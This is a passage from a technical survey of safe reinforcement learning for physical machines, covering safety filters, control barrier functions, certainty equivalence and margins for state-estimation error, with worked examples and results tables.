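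Both filtered policies also learned more slowly than plain TD3. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the critic, which learned the value of corrected currents, and the actor, which improved its choices using the critic's values for uncorrected currents. The critic had little data on uncorrected currents because the battery never received them.

### Learning the model from random motion

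Kushwaha and Biron address the same mismatch by penalising the actor for actions that break the barrier condition, which moves its output towards actions the critic has learned to evaluate. They also test how far a filter can rely on a learned model. Their *Koopman* model adds 32 nonlinear functions of the state to the state itself and fits a linear rule for how this extended state changes. Because the rule is linear, the filter remains a quadratic program even when the machine's motion is nonlinear.

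The model learns from 10,000 random transitions. The researchers measure its errors in h on another 2,000 and take the 95th percentile as a margin ρ. The filter then requires

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state) + ρ.

The table compares SAC alone, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and SAC with the filter. Each entry gives the share of steps with a violation, then the return, averaged over three training runs.

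| Task | Margin ρ | SAC alone | Lagrange multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.0009 | 23.0%; 88.5 | 20.4%; 34.0 | 0.0%; 88.6 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5%; 195.8 | 1.5%; 194.3 | 0.4%; 170.6 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8%; 3,803 | 3.3%; 2,801 | 37.0%; 2,607 |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9%; 7,741 | 97.7%; 6,781 | 82.8%; 2,290 |

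With the filter, the cart had no reported violations and the same return as without any limit. The Lagrangian baseline's return varied between training runs by 33.4, almost as much as its average. However, the published figures seem inconsistent. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so while safe it could never be more than 0.4 m from either limit. Yet the smallest reported value of h, the distance to a limit, is about 1.94. The safety cost is also 9.6 both with and without the filter. The filter may have used a much wider limit than the stated one, which would make zero violations far less impressive.

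On the quadrotor, the original altitude limit had the same problem as h = d for the vehicle, because thrust affects height only through acceleration. Kushwaha and Biron therefore used a weighted sum of height and vertical speed. The filter then cut violations from 12.5% to 0.4%, but plain SAC with a fixed penalty had a 0.7% violation rate and a higher return (192.7).

The filter performed poorly on the walking and running robots because their speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, which the linear rule cannot predict. The resulting margins were so large that the motors often could not satisfy the condition, and the filter had to use slack. The condition became even harder to meet once a robot was far over the limit. At the walker's worst value, h = −7.81, the formula requires h to rise to about −0.08 in a single step.

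The margin is still useful as a warning. Engineers can compute ρ before training any policy, and in these experiments it separated the two tasks where the filter worked from the two where it didn't.

### Learning the filter itself

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quadratic program of a predictive filter but uses PPO to learn the numbers in its constraints. The reward penalises violations and unnecessary corrections. The filter is thus a policy trained with penalties, but its structure makes it easier to analyse than an ordinary neural network.

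In tests on a simulated cart and pole, the filter received a standard controller's commands with random disturbances added. At the highest disturbance level, 85.3% of steps broke a limit without a filter, and 9.6% did with an ordinary neural network as the filter. With the learned quadratic program, no steps did in 100 runs. This program also needed about 36 times less computation than a conventional predictive filter.

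The conventional filter found no valid plan at that disturbance level. At a lower level, in a task where the cart had to follow a moving target, violations occurred in 68.1% of steps with the filter and 23.3% without any filter. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the filter's short planning horizon. The filter also used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, and it apparently lacked the fallback to an earlier plan that Wabersich and Zeilinger include.

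The word "verifiable" in the title refers to a test for machines with linear dynamics. The test computes the worst violation that the filter could allow one step later, over all safe states and commands. If there is none, the machine stays safe indefinitely. The filter learns without a model, but the test requires one. The test also assumes that the quadratic program is solved exactly, while the fast version of the filter stops after a fixed number of iterations, typically about ten. The paper gives no completed certificate for its test machines, so the evidence for their safety is the violation count.

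A barrier function can also be part of the controller. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks to predict a robot's motion and another to represent the barrier function h. At every step, the controller samples many plans, discards or repairs those that break the barrier condition, and executes the first action of the best remaining plan.

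The learned h has a bounded *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. With a constant of 1, for example, an error of 5 cm in the predicted position changes h by at most 0.05. The controller can therefore subtract an allowance for the spread of its predictions without calculating h for every possible outcome.

Kaypak and colleagues tested five trained controllers on each of six simulated navigation tasks, with 1,000 runs per task in total, and had no safety violations. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 84.8% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, even though it had ten times as many training runs. The barrier slowed the robots slightly in some cases. On two tasks, a similar planner that simply penalised predicted unsafe states was also safe in every run and earned 4% to 7% more reward.

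The controller learns what is safe partly from a simulated laser scanner, which labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. For robots with momentum, the labelling program uses a braking-distance formula supplied by an engineer, enlarging the robot's body in proportion to the square of its approach speed.

### What the guarantees assume

The most common objection to filters is that safety then depends on the model instead of the policy. On the real drone, the largest error in the filter's model was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed the filter for errors up to 0.052 (the mean plus three standard deviations) because the largest errors were outliers. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but the proof assumes that the error never exceeds the bound. Kushwaha and Biron's margin has a similar weakness, because it covers 95% of the errors made during random motion, and a trained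 policy visits different states, where errors may be larger.

Making the filter more cautious can increase violations. Kushwaha and Biron varied η on the walker, with a single training run for each new value. At η = 0.9, violations occurred in 37% of steps. At 0.7, the violation rate was only 6.7%, mostly because the robot barely walked: the filter overrode the policy in 85% of steps, and the return fell from about 2,600 to 26. At 0.5, the strictest setting, the motors could rarely satisfy the condition, so the filter relied on slack almost all the time and violations rose to 84.5%.

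Most of the proofs also assume that the filter knows the current state. The barrier condition uses the values of h, f and g at x, and a predictive filter plans from x. Kaypak and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller observes the state. The benchmark behind the cart and quadrotor tasks, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), can add noise to the measured state, but a filter's proof does not automatically cover that noise. For the real drone, an external motion-capture system measured the position, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

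A modest sensor error can change the filter's decision a lot. When the vehicle is 40 m from the wall and moving at 18 m/s, it has to brake at 2.9 m/s² or more. If its sensor reads 45 m, the filter accepts braking at 1.5 m/s².

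## Why a guarantee for the true state can fail for an estimate

In the last example, the filter applied a correct formula to a wrong distance. It chose the action that would be right if the estimate were the true state, which control engineers call *certainty equivalence*. Most practical controllers work this way. The method is optimal for one class of problems, and the conditions for that result help explain why safety guarantees can fail.

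### When certainty equivalence is optimal

An engineer can design the best estimator and, separately, the best controller for a machine whose state is known exactly, then connect the two. The classical *separation principle* is that, under certain assumptions, no controller with the same sensor readings has a lower expected cost than this combination.

A single step shows why. Suppose a cart is at position x, the controller can shift it by u, and the cost is (x + u)² + u². The controller has only an estimate x̂, whose error averages zero and has variance P. The expected cost is then

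(x̂ + u)² + u² + P.

The uncertainty adds P to the cost whatever the controller does, so the best shift is −x̂/2, just as it would be with an exact position. The theorem for many steps needs five conditions:

- The next state and the sensor readings depend linearly on the state and the action.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The noise is Gaussian.
- Neither the state nor the action has a limit.
- The estimator receives the action that the machine actually executes.

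The Gaussian condition matters least. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that the initial state can have any distribution, although the best estimate is then harder to compute. *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) includes the last condition, which people often forget, in its discussion of the principle.

Certainty equivalence is no longer optimal when a safety limit is added. Suppose a position beyond 1 m adds 100 to the cost, and the cart's estimated position is 1.4 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Certainty equivalence moves the cart by −0.7 m, to an estimated 0.7 m. The true position still has a 7% chance of being beyond the limit, and the expected cost is 7.7. Moving the cart by −1 m takes more effort but lowers the expected cost to 1.3. The best action therefore depends on the uncertainty as well as the estimate.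 *Chance Constrained Covariance Control for Linear Stochastic Systems With Output Feedback* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for limits that must hold with a stated probability, where a controller with a very uncertain estimate may need extra effort to steer further from an obstacle.

Bounds on the action are less of a problem. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that certainty equivalence remains optimal one step ahead for linear control with such bounds, and looks for the part of the state space where it is also optimal over longer horizons. Over several steps, a bounded action may be too weak to correct a large deviation later, so acting early can be better when the state is uncertain.

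Nonlinear policies cause a different problem. With a linear policy, the action for the average state equals the average of the actions for all the possible states. This does not hold for a policy that accelerates fully when the distance is above 40 m and brakes fully when it is below. If the estimate is 40.1 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, the policy accelerates, even though there is a 48% chance that the true distance is below 40 m and the policy should brake.

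A more general form of separation still holds. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that an estimator can pass on its whole belief instead of a single estimate, and that a controller acting on this belief can be optimal. But finding that controller usually takes far too much computation. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds how much worse certainty equivalence can be than the optimal policy. The bound grows with the estimation error and with how sharply the cost and the dynamics change with the state, so it is reassuring for smooth costs but of little use for a penalty that jumps from 0 to 100 at the edge of the safe set.

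### Doyle's counterexample

Certainty equivalence can be fragile even where it is optimal, because the proof of optimality assumes an exact model. Let m be the real effect of an action divided by its effect in the model, so m = 1.1 means the actuator is 10% stronger than expected. The *gain margin*, one measure of robustness, is the range of m over which the machine remains stable. An optimal linear controller that receives the exact state keeps the machine stable for every m above one half.

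*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that a controller designed for linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (LQG) has no guaranteed stability margins when a Kalman filter supplies the state estimate.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables and one sensor, and *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra. Let f measure how strongly the controller reacts to the estimate, and d how strongly the estimator reacts to new readings. One of the conditions for stability is

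m < 1 + 1/(df).

The table compares the stable ranges for moderate and very large gains.

| Gains | Stable range of m with the exact state | Stable range of m with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| f = d = 4.24 | Above 0.47 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| f = d = 10,000 | Above 0.0002 | 0.9999 to 1.00000001 |

The estimator causes this fragility because it predicts the machine's response from the model. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the prediction is wrong by an amount that depends on the action. The controller then reacts to this error, and its new action causes further error. The same kind of error occurs in a vehicle if worn brakes slow it at 4 m/s² and the estimator assumes 5. After one second, the predicted speed is 1 m/s too low unless new readings correct it. A safety filter can cause a similar error if it changes the policy's action but the estimator still receives the original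 one.

Many controllers with a Kalman filter are robust, but Doyle's result shows that their margins are not guaranteed, so engineers have to check each design. A learned policy has no such guarantee either, so good results with the exact state are weak evidence that the same policy will work with an estimator.

### A vehicle at the limit of its brakes

A stable controller can still break a safety limit. The vehicle in the earlier example can stop before a wall only if v² ≤ 2bd. Suppose its estimated distance from the wall is 40 m and its estimated speed is 20 m/s, which is exactly on the limit for b = 5 m/s². If the distance can be wrong by 2 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the vehicle may actually be 38 m away and moving at 20.5 m/s. It then needs 42 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s even under full braking.

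To allow for both errors, the estimated speed v̂ at 40 m must satisfy

(v̂ + 0.5)² ≤ 2 · 5 · (40 − 2),

which lowers the highest permitted speed from 20 to about 19 m/s. The two errors matter equally here, because at 20 m/s each extra metre per second adds about 4 m to the stopping distance. At 30 m/s it adds about 6 m, so accurate speed readings matter more for faster vehicles.

These are the worst errors in the range, but typical errors are also a problem. As before, let h(x) = d − v²/(2b), the distance left after full braking. For small errors,

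h(x) ≈ h(x̂) + ∇h(x̂) · (x − x̂).

On the estimated limit, h(x̂) is zero. If the true state is distributed symmetrically around the estimate, the other term is positive as often as it is negative. The probability that the vehicle is beyond the true limit is therefore one half. (The curve in v² raises it very slightly, to 50.1% for normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 1 m and 0.25 m/s.)

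This argument does not depend on the size of the error. A sensor that is ten times as accurate makes the violations ten times smaller, but about as frequent. Staying further from the limit makes them rarer. With the same standard deviations and an estimated speed of 19 m/s, the probability of being beyond the limit falls to about 0.2%.

Violations of some limits are also easier to correct than others. A charger that reaches 4.21 V can reduce the current at the next step. But once a vehicle is moving too fast to stop before a wall, it will hit the wall even if every later estimate is exact.

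A policy that runs along the limit is therefore the most vulnerable to estimation error. Successful training tends to produce such policies, because the best policy usually uses its whole budget. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots that had to run fast without breaking a speed limit or leaving a track. They trained the policies using PPO with a PID multiplier and a budget of 5, then added a small error to the observations, chosen at every step to maximize the reward.

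| Robot | Steps per run | Cost without error | Cost with error | Return without error | Return with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 0.2 | 184 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone | 100 | 0.0 | 79 | 346 | 359 |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 1.3 | 121 | 703 | 714 |

The robots broke their limits for much of the run while their returns went up, so an engineer who monitored only the return would have missed the violations. But no ordinary sensor produces errors this harmful at every step. When Liu and colleagues instead chose errors that changed the policy's actions as much as possible in risky states, the car's cost rose only to 3.7. The direction of an error can matter much more than how much it changes the action.

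### How a steep policy amplifies errors

An estimation error can also lead to a violation from a state well inside the limit, because it changes the action. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat this change as a disturbance. Let π be the whole controller, including any filter. Then

π(x̂) = π(x) + w, with ‖w‖ ≤ Lε,

where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant and ε is the largest estimation error. The inequality follows directly from the definition of L. The machine moves as if the controller knew the true state and an outside disturbance changed each action by up to Lε.

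For a control barrier function, the condition at the true state becomes

∇h(x)(f(x) + g(x)π(x̂)) ≥ −α(h(x)) − ‖∇h(x)g(x)‖ · Lε.

When the state is exact, the last term of the inequality is zero and h cannot fall below zero. An estimation error means h can still be falling when it reaches zero. If α(h) = kh, the last term is never larger than c, and the inequality also holds a little way outside the safe set, then h can fall as far as −c/k, so the guarantee covers a larger set than the one the engineer specified.

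The vehicle's filter shows how much steepness matters. At an estimated 40 m and 18 m/s, with k = 1 per second, it accepts braking at 2.9 m/s². If the vehicle is actually at 38 m and 18.5 m/s, it should brake at 4.0 m/s² or more. With k = 5 per second and the same two states, the filter allows full throttle, 3 m/s², when the true state permits only 0.1 m/s². Raising k from 1 to 5 lets the vehicle approach the wall faster before the filter intervenes, but it also makes the permitted acceleration five times as sensitive to an error in distance.

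A policy that switches between full throttle and full braking is the extreme case because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Near the switching point, an estimation error of a millimetre can change the acceleration by 8 m/s². The action bounds prevent a larger change, and the action is wrong only while the true and estimated states are on opposite sides of the switching point.

Neural networks usually have a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be large. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the standard upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. If each of three layers can at most triple the difference between two inputs, the whole network can increase it by at most a factor of 27. The true constant may be much smaller, because the layers rarely all amplify the same difference by their maximum amounts.

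Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor that extended 1 unit to each side of the centre. The robot's reference path reached 2 units from the centre, so the filter had to intervene repeatedly. They shifted the estimate so that the robot always appeared to be further inside the safe set than it was. An ordinary barrier filter failed at an error setting of 0.1, which shifts the estimated position by only about 0.08 at the corridor's edge. In their theory, the original safe set stays protected for errors up to r/L, where r is the size of the disturbance to the action that the filter is designed to absorb. An ordinary filter has r = 0, so the theory guarantees no tolerance for estimation error.

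### Bias, lag and actions that affect the estimate

The one-half argument assumes symmetric errors. Suppose the distance estimate is 2 m too long on average, with the same random errors as before. A vehicle on the estimated limit then has a 92% probability of being beyond the true limit. Averaging more readings pushes this probability toward 100%, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes cancelled the bias.

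Lag also tends to make the vehicle seem safer than it is. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 seconds old and the vehicle is accelerating at 3 m/s². When the estimated distance is 40 m and the estimated speed is 20 m/s, the true values are already 38 m and 20.3 m/s, and the vehicle needs 41.2 m to stop. The danger comes from the delay before the vehicle starts to brake. Under full braking, the same lag is almost harmless, because the distance estimate is still 2 m too long but the speed estimate is now 0.5 m/s too high, and these errors cancel in the stopping calculation.

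A policy's actions can also change its estimation error, which control theorists call a *dual effect*. For example, a robot that turns away from a ball loses track of it. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) gives an example in which the controller receives encoded measurements over a network. The controller's first action affects how accurately it can estimate the next state, and the best first action differs from the certainty-equivalent one.

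Certainty equivalence also gives a controller no reason to gather information, and Bozkurt and colleagues point out that it would never accept a penalty to measure the true state. Suppose a robot could stop for one step, with a penalty of 0.1, to measure its distance from an obstacle exactly. If going ahead without the measurement carries a 1% risk of a collision with a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 1, so stopping is worthwhile. But a controller that treats its estimate as exact assigns no value to the measurement.

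According to *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (Houska, 2023), engineers can often neglect this effect when errors are small and the system has no constraints, but some nonlinear systems can be stabilised only by a controller that accounts for it. Measuring the error bound ε is also difficult for a learned policy. If engineers record estimation errors while a cautious person drives, the bound may be too small for a policy that drives faster and brakes later.

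### What remains of each guarantee

A fixed action bound uses no estimate and so loses nothing. Penalties, budgets and filters all lose something.

A large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe if the policy acts on the true state. If it acts on an estimate, this guarantee can fail however small the error is. The policy that is optimal for exact states may approach the wall exactly at the limit, where it incurs no penalty. Raising the penalty from a thousand to a million then does not change its behaviour, and the same small error still takes it over the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent may choose a collision despite a penalty of 100 if its value function extrapolates poorly. Estimation errors make this more likely because they can give the network combinations of inputs it never received in training.

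A limit on average cost can still hold despite estimation errors if the policy trains on estimates with the same errors as those in deployment, and the training program counts violations from the true state. The measured average then includes the effect of the errors. This is not the case for a policy trained on exact states. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost of such a policy, which grows with the size of the error and with how sharply the policy responds to changes in the state, but the bound is too loose for practical use. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, an error that shifts the action probabilities by 1% gives a bound above 900, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

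A budget can also fail because the policy remembers too little. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study policies that use only the last l actions and l + 1 observations. They assume that each new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fraction κ, so that old information gradually stops mattering. A policy that meets its budget in the simplified model can then exceed it in the real system by up to

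δ = 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, bringing δ below 1 takes a memory of 15 steps. The researchers' test used a small grid world with five possible observations and four actions, but 15 steps still allow more than 10²⁰ histories, far too many for a method that stores a value for each. Subtracting δ from the budget restores the guarantee for policies that meet the stricter budget in the model. The guarantee for learning is weaker because it covers only the average over all the policies that training produces, so the final one may still exceed its budget.

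A filter gives the strongest guarantee, that the machine never leaves the safe set, but the guarantee fails as soon as the filter evaluates its condition at the wrong state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem for filters that plan an escape. The simulated escape starts from the estimate, while the real one starts from the true state, which is unknown. During the real escape, the backup policy also acts on new estimates, so the machine can leave the simulated path even if the model is exact.

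A filter can also lose its guarantee that a permitted action exists. At an estimated 40 m from the wall and 20 m/s, full braking just satisfies the barrier condition. If the next reading corrects the distance to 38 m at the same speed, the condition with k = 1 requires braking at 5.5 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². A predictive filter has the same problem. Its fallback is the unused part of the last plan, and from the corrected position that plan ends 2 m beyond the wall.

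## Tightening the limits by a bound on estimation error

The cautious response to estimation error is to assume the worst case. If the error never exceeds ε, the true state lies within ε of the estimate, so an action that is safe for every state in that range is safe for the machine. This guarantee requires tightening each limit by a distance, called the *margin*, to allow for the error.

### A robot on a track

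Suppose a robot on a straight track chooses its own speed u and must not pass x_max = 10 m. With h = x_max − x and α(h) = γh, the barrier condition is u ≤ γ(x_max − x). (Here γ is a rate, like k in the earlier examples, and not a discount factor.) The robot has only an estimate x̂, and in the worst case it is really at x̂ + ε. The condition becomes

u ≤ γ(x_max − x̂ − ε).

With γ = 1 per second and an estimated position of 9 m, which is 1 m from the limit, the robot could move at up to 1.0 m/s if the estimate were exact. An error bound of ε = 0.4 m lowers this to 0.6 m/s. Ten metres from the limit, the same error bound lowers the permitted speed by only 4%. As the robot approaches the limit, it slows down and stops at an estimated position of 9.6 m, so its true position is between 9.2 and 10 m. If a new reading then moves the estimate to 9.8 m, the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s or more.

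Only errors in one direction are dangerous. If the robot is really at 8.6 m when the estimate is 9 m, it drives more slowly than necessary. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this fact for linear systems. Its estimator computes the quantities in the barrier condition directly, and the filter subtracts only a bound on how far they can be overestimated.

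### The measurement-robust barrier

For a general machine, write F(x) = ∇h(x)f(x) for the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and G(x) = ∇h(x)g(x) for the effect of each unit of action on h. We want an action u with

F(x) + G(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

for every x within ε of x̂. A filter can't check infinitely many states one by one. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, bound each part with a Lipschitz constant instead:

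- F(x) ≥ F(x̂) − L_F ε, because the machine may be drifting towards the limit faster than the estimate suggests;
- α(h(x)) ≥ α(h(x̂)) − L_α ε, because it may be closer to the limit;
- G(x)u ≥ G(x̂)u − L_G ε‖u‖, because the action may have a different effect.

Adding the three lines gives a condition that uses only the estimate:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖).

A function h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if there is always an action that strictly satisfies this condition. On the track, F is zero and G is −1 everywhere, so only the middle term, γε, remains, which gives the same speed limit as before.

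The last term grows with the size of the action because an error in G is multiplied by u. Suppose the estimate places a robot 50 cm from the centre of an obstacle, moving at right angles to the line between them, so its distance should not be changing at that moment. If the estimate is wrong by 10 cm along the direction of travel, the robot may really be approaching the obstacle at about 0.2 m/s when commanded to move at 1 m/s, and twice as fast when the command is doubled.

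This term also changes the optimisation problem from a quadratic program to a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast to solve. More seriously, the problem may have no solution. If ‖G(x̂)‖ is smaller than L_G ε, a stronger action reduces the safety margin, because the uncertainty about its effect outweighs the benefit. The condition can then hold only where taking no action already satisfies it. So a barrier function that is valid for exact states may not be measurement-robust, even with no limits on the motors.

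Bounding the terms separately can also make the filter more cautious than the error requires. In the example of the vehicle approaching a wall, suppose the estimates are off by up to 2 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. Under full braking, F(x) = −v and G(x)u = v, so the two terms cancel at any speed. The condition still subtracts 0.5 m/s for each term, as if the vehicle were both faster and slower than estimated. With γ = 1 per second, this lowers the highest permitted speed at 40 m from 19.0 to 18.7 m/s, even with the smallest constants that cover these errors.

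### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that balances by moving its wheels. They subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured lean angle. With this error, an ordinary barrier filter let the machine leave its safe set, but the measurement-robust filter with ε = 0.2 kept it inside.

In a more realistic test, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and lean from a virtual camera. The ordinary filter failed again and the robust one succeeded. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run. The researchers also approximated the Lipschitz constants by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can underestimate the true constant but never overestimate it.

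Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They combined the condition with a backup policy, so that the filter checked a simulated escape at every step, and ran it on a Segway 250 times per second. A stereo camera with an inertial sensor supplied the position estimate. The wheel encoders and a second inertial sensor measured speed and lean accurately enough that the filter needed a margin only for position. They compared the camera's estimates with motion-capture recordings and set the error bound ε to 0.4 m.

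The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a limit at 2 m. With an ordinary backup filter, the Segway's estimated position stayed within the limit, but its true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m gave the same result, with the ordinary filter failing after 3 seconds. The Segway test is good evidence that the margin matters on a real machine, but the published comparison shows only one trajectory for each filter.

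### A margin that does not need ε in advance

The *robust control barrier function* of Nanayakkara and colleagues uses a different margin:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ r‖G(x̂)‖ + s‖G(x̂)‖²,

where r and s are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. The condition contains no error bound. Engineers need ε only to work out what the finished filter guarantees.

The proof builds on the disturbance bound from the last section. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the filtered controller, an estimation error lowers the left side of the barrier condition at the true state by at most ‖G(x)‖Lε. When Lε is no larger than r, the first margin term covers this loss and the original safe set stays protected. For larger errors, the second term limits the damage. The remaining loss is ‖G‖(Lε − r) − s‖G‖², which can never exceed (Lε − r)²/(4s). With α(h) = γh, a machine that starts inside the safe set therefore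 always satisfies

h(x) ≥ −(Lε − r)²/(4sγ).

For the robot on the track, r = s = 0.2 again gives a permitted speed of 0.6 m/s at an estimated 9 m. If the position error is 0.6 m, the estimate settles at 9.6 m and the robot stops at 10.2 m. This overshoot of 0.2 m is exactly the bound in the formula. A measurement-robust filter designed for ε = 0.4 m would produce the same motion, but its theorem gives no guarantee once the error exceeds 0.4 m.

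In one of the paper's examples, a machine starts slightly outside its safe set. With a large enough error, its state grows without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stays bounded under the robust one. Staying bounded is useful for recovering from a violation, although the measurement-robust theorem does not apply to machines that start outside the safe set.

If actions are unlimited, every ordinary barrier function is also a robust one. But increasing r and s does not always increase the tolerated error, because a larger margin can make the controller steeper, which raises L and may lower r/L. In the simulated corridor from the last section, setting r = 0 and s = 1 reduced the violations but did not stop them, whereas sufficiently large positive values of both kept the robot inside at an error setting of 0.25. But large values reduce performance. With r = s = 2 and an error setting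 of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and stopped following its path.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara et al., 2025) therefore chooses new values of r and s at every step. Its program samples possible states around the estimate, computes how much the filter's action varies between them, and picks the values that minimize the possible violation. This makes the filter depend on the error bound again, and it makes the guarantee approximate because the samples may not include the most dangerous state.

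### When the safe direction is uncertain

Requiring an action to be safe for every possible state can rule out steering in either direction. Suppose the estimate places an obstacle straight ahead, but the error is large enough that the obstacle may be to the left or to the right. Steering either way is then dangerous in one of the two cases, so braking may be the only action that is safe in both.

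Rober and colleagues avoid this with a compromise. Their drift-measurement-robust filter uses

min over possible states s of [F(s) + α(h(s))] + G(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter uses the worst case for the robot's drift and its distance to the limit, but computes the action's effect at the estimated state, which lets the robot commit to one side of the obstacle. The action may still affect the barrier function h differently at the true state. After choosing an action, the filter can compute the largest such difference. If the action satisfies the filter's condition by at least that margin, the barrier condition holds at the true state at that moment. The published results include collision counts but not how often the actions passed this check.

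The second filter replaces the minimisation with a neural network that outputs the margin. The network's inputs are the estimate and an error bound for each part of the state, so the same network can be used with different sensors. It first learns to imitate the worst-case calculation. Training then continues on simulated runs, with penalties for violations at the true state, for changing the controller's commands and for large margins. This further training lets the margin shrink where the worst-case calculation makes it larger than necessary.

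The researchers compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to fly past an obstacle with a 25 cm radius. They ran each setting 1,000 times. In each run, the estimate had a random offset within the bound that stayed constant throughout the run.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error setting 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error setting 0.3 | Time to goal at 0.3 | Computing time per step |
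|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust barrier, r = s = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier, r = s = 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust barrier, adjusted at every step | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One action safe for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
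| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

At the larger error, adjusting r and s at every step was hardly safer than using no margin. The learned margin prevented every violation and made the flight only about 1% longer. The filter that searched for a single action that was safe in all possible states was equally safe, but 2% of its runs never reached the goal, and it needed about 80 times as much computing time as the learned margin.

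Indecision was a bigger problem in a simpler test with a robot moving on a plane, where filters of this kind often took much longer or ran out of time. The adjusted robust barrier had no collisions with errors up to 0.2 m but failed increasingly often from 0.3 m. The worst-case drift filter and the learned margin avoided every collision with errors up to 0.5 m, twice the obstacle's radius. The test did not include the measurement-robust barrier of Dean and colleagues.

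### Keeping an escape within the action bounds

Every condition so far can require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. The output-feedback backup barrier of van Wijk and colleagues instead starts from an escape maneuver that respects the action bounds and checks whether that maneuver would work from every possible true state.

1. The filter simulates the backup policy from the estimate for T seconds, without any new sensor readings.
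2. It draws an envelope around this path that contains the true path under the same actions.
3. It tightens the safety limit along the path by the largest drop in h that is possible inside the envelope.
4. It tightens the final condition in the same way, so that the true state must end in a *backup set*, a small region where the backup policy can keep the machine from then on.

The envelope's radius follows from how quickly two paths can separate. The estimated and true states start at most δ apart. Let L_f and L_g be the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and ū the largest backup action. The distance between the paths then grows at a rate of at most (L_f + L_g ū) times its current value, so after τ seconds it is at most

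δ · exp((L_f + L_g ū)τ).

If the bracket equals 1 per second, the envelope grows to 7.4 times its original width after 2 seconds and 20 times after 3. Fast-changing dynamics or a long escape can make the margin larger than the whole safe set.

A bound specific to the system can be much tighter. For a linear system, the actions cancel from the difference between the two paths, so its growth depends only on the matrix A that describes the machine's own motion. Van Wijk and colleagues use this in their first simulation, in which a controller sets the acceleration of an object that must stay within 2 units of the centre. The bracket in the general formula is 1 per second here, so for an initial error of 0.2 the formula gives a bound of 1.48 over the 2-second escape. The linear bound is 0.48, which leaves the object far more room to move.

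For nonlinear systems, a second version of the envelope also accounts for new readings that arrive during the escape. It works best when the backup policy brings nearby trajectories closer together.

If the estimate starts in the tightened set, a safe action within the bounds always exists. The theorem guarantees only that the backup policy works, so the optimisation that looks for the action closest to the policy's choice can still fail. If it does, the backup policy takes over. At the end of the last section, a corrected distance left the vehicle with too little braking force. The envelope prevents this by reserving room for such corrections in advance.

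The proof needs several assumptions:

- The sensor noise never exceeds a known bound.
- The estimator has a known error bound δ at every moment, and the error stays below a fixed value inside the backup set.
- The backup policy can keep the machine in the backup set despite the disturbance that this remaining error causes in its actions.
- The model of the machine is exact.

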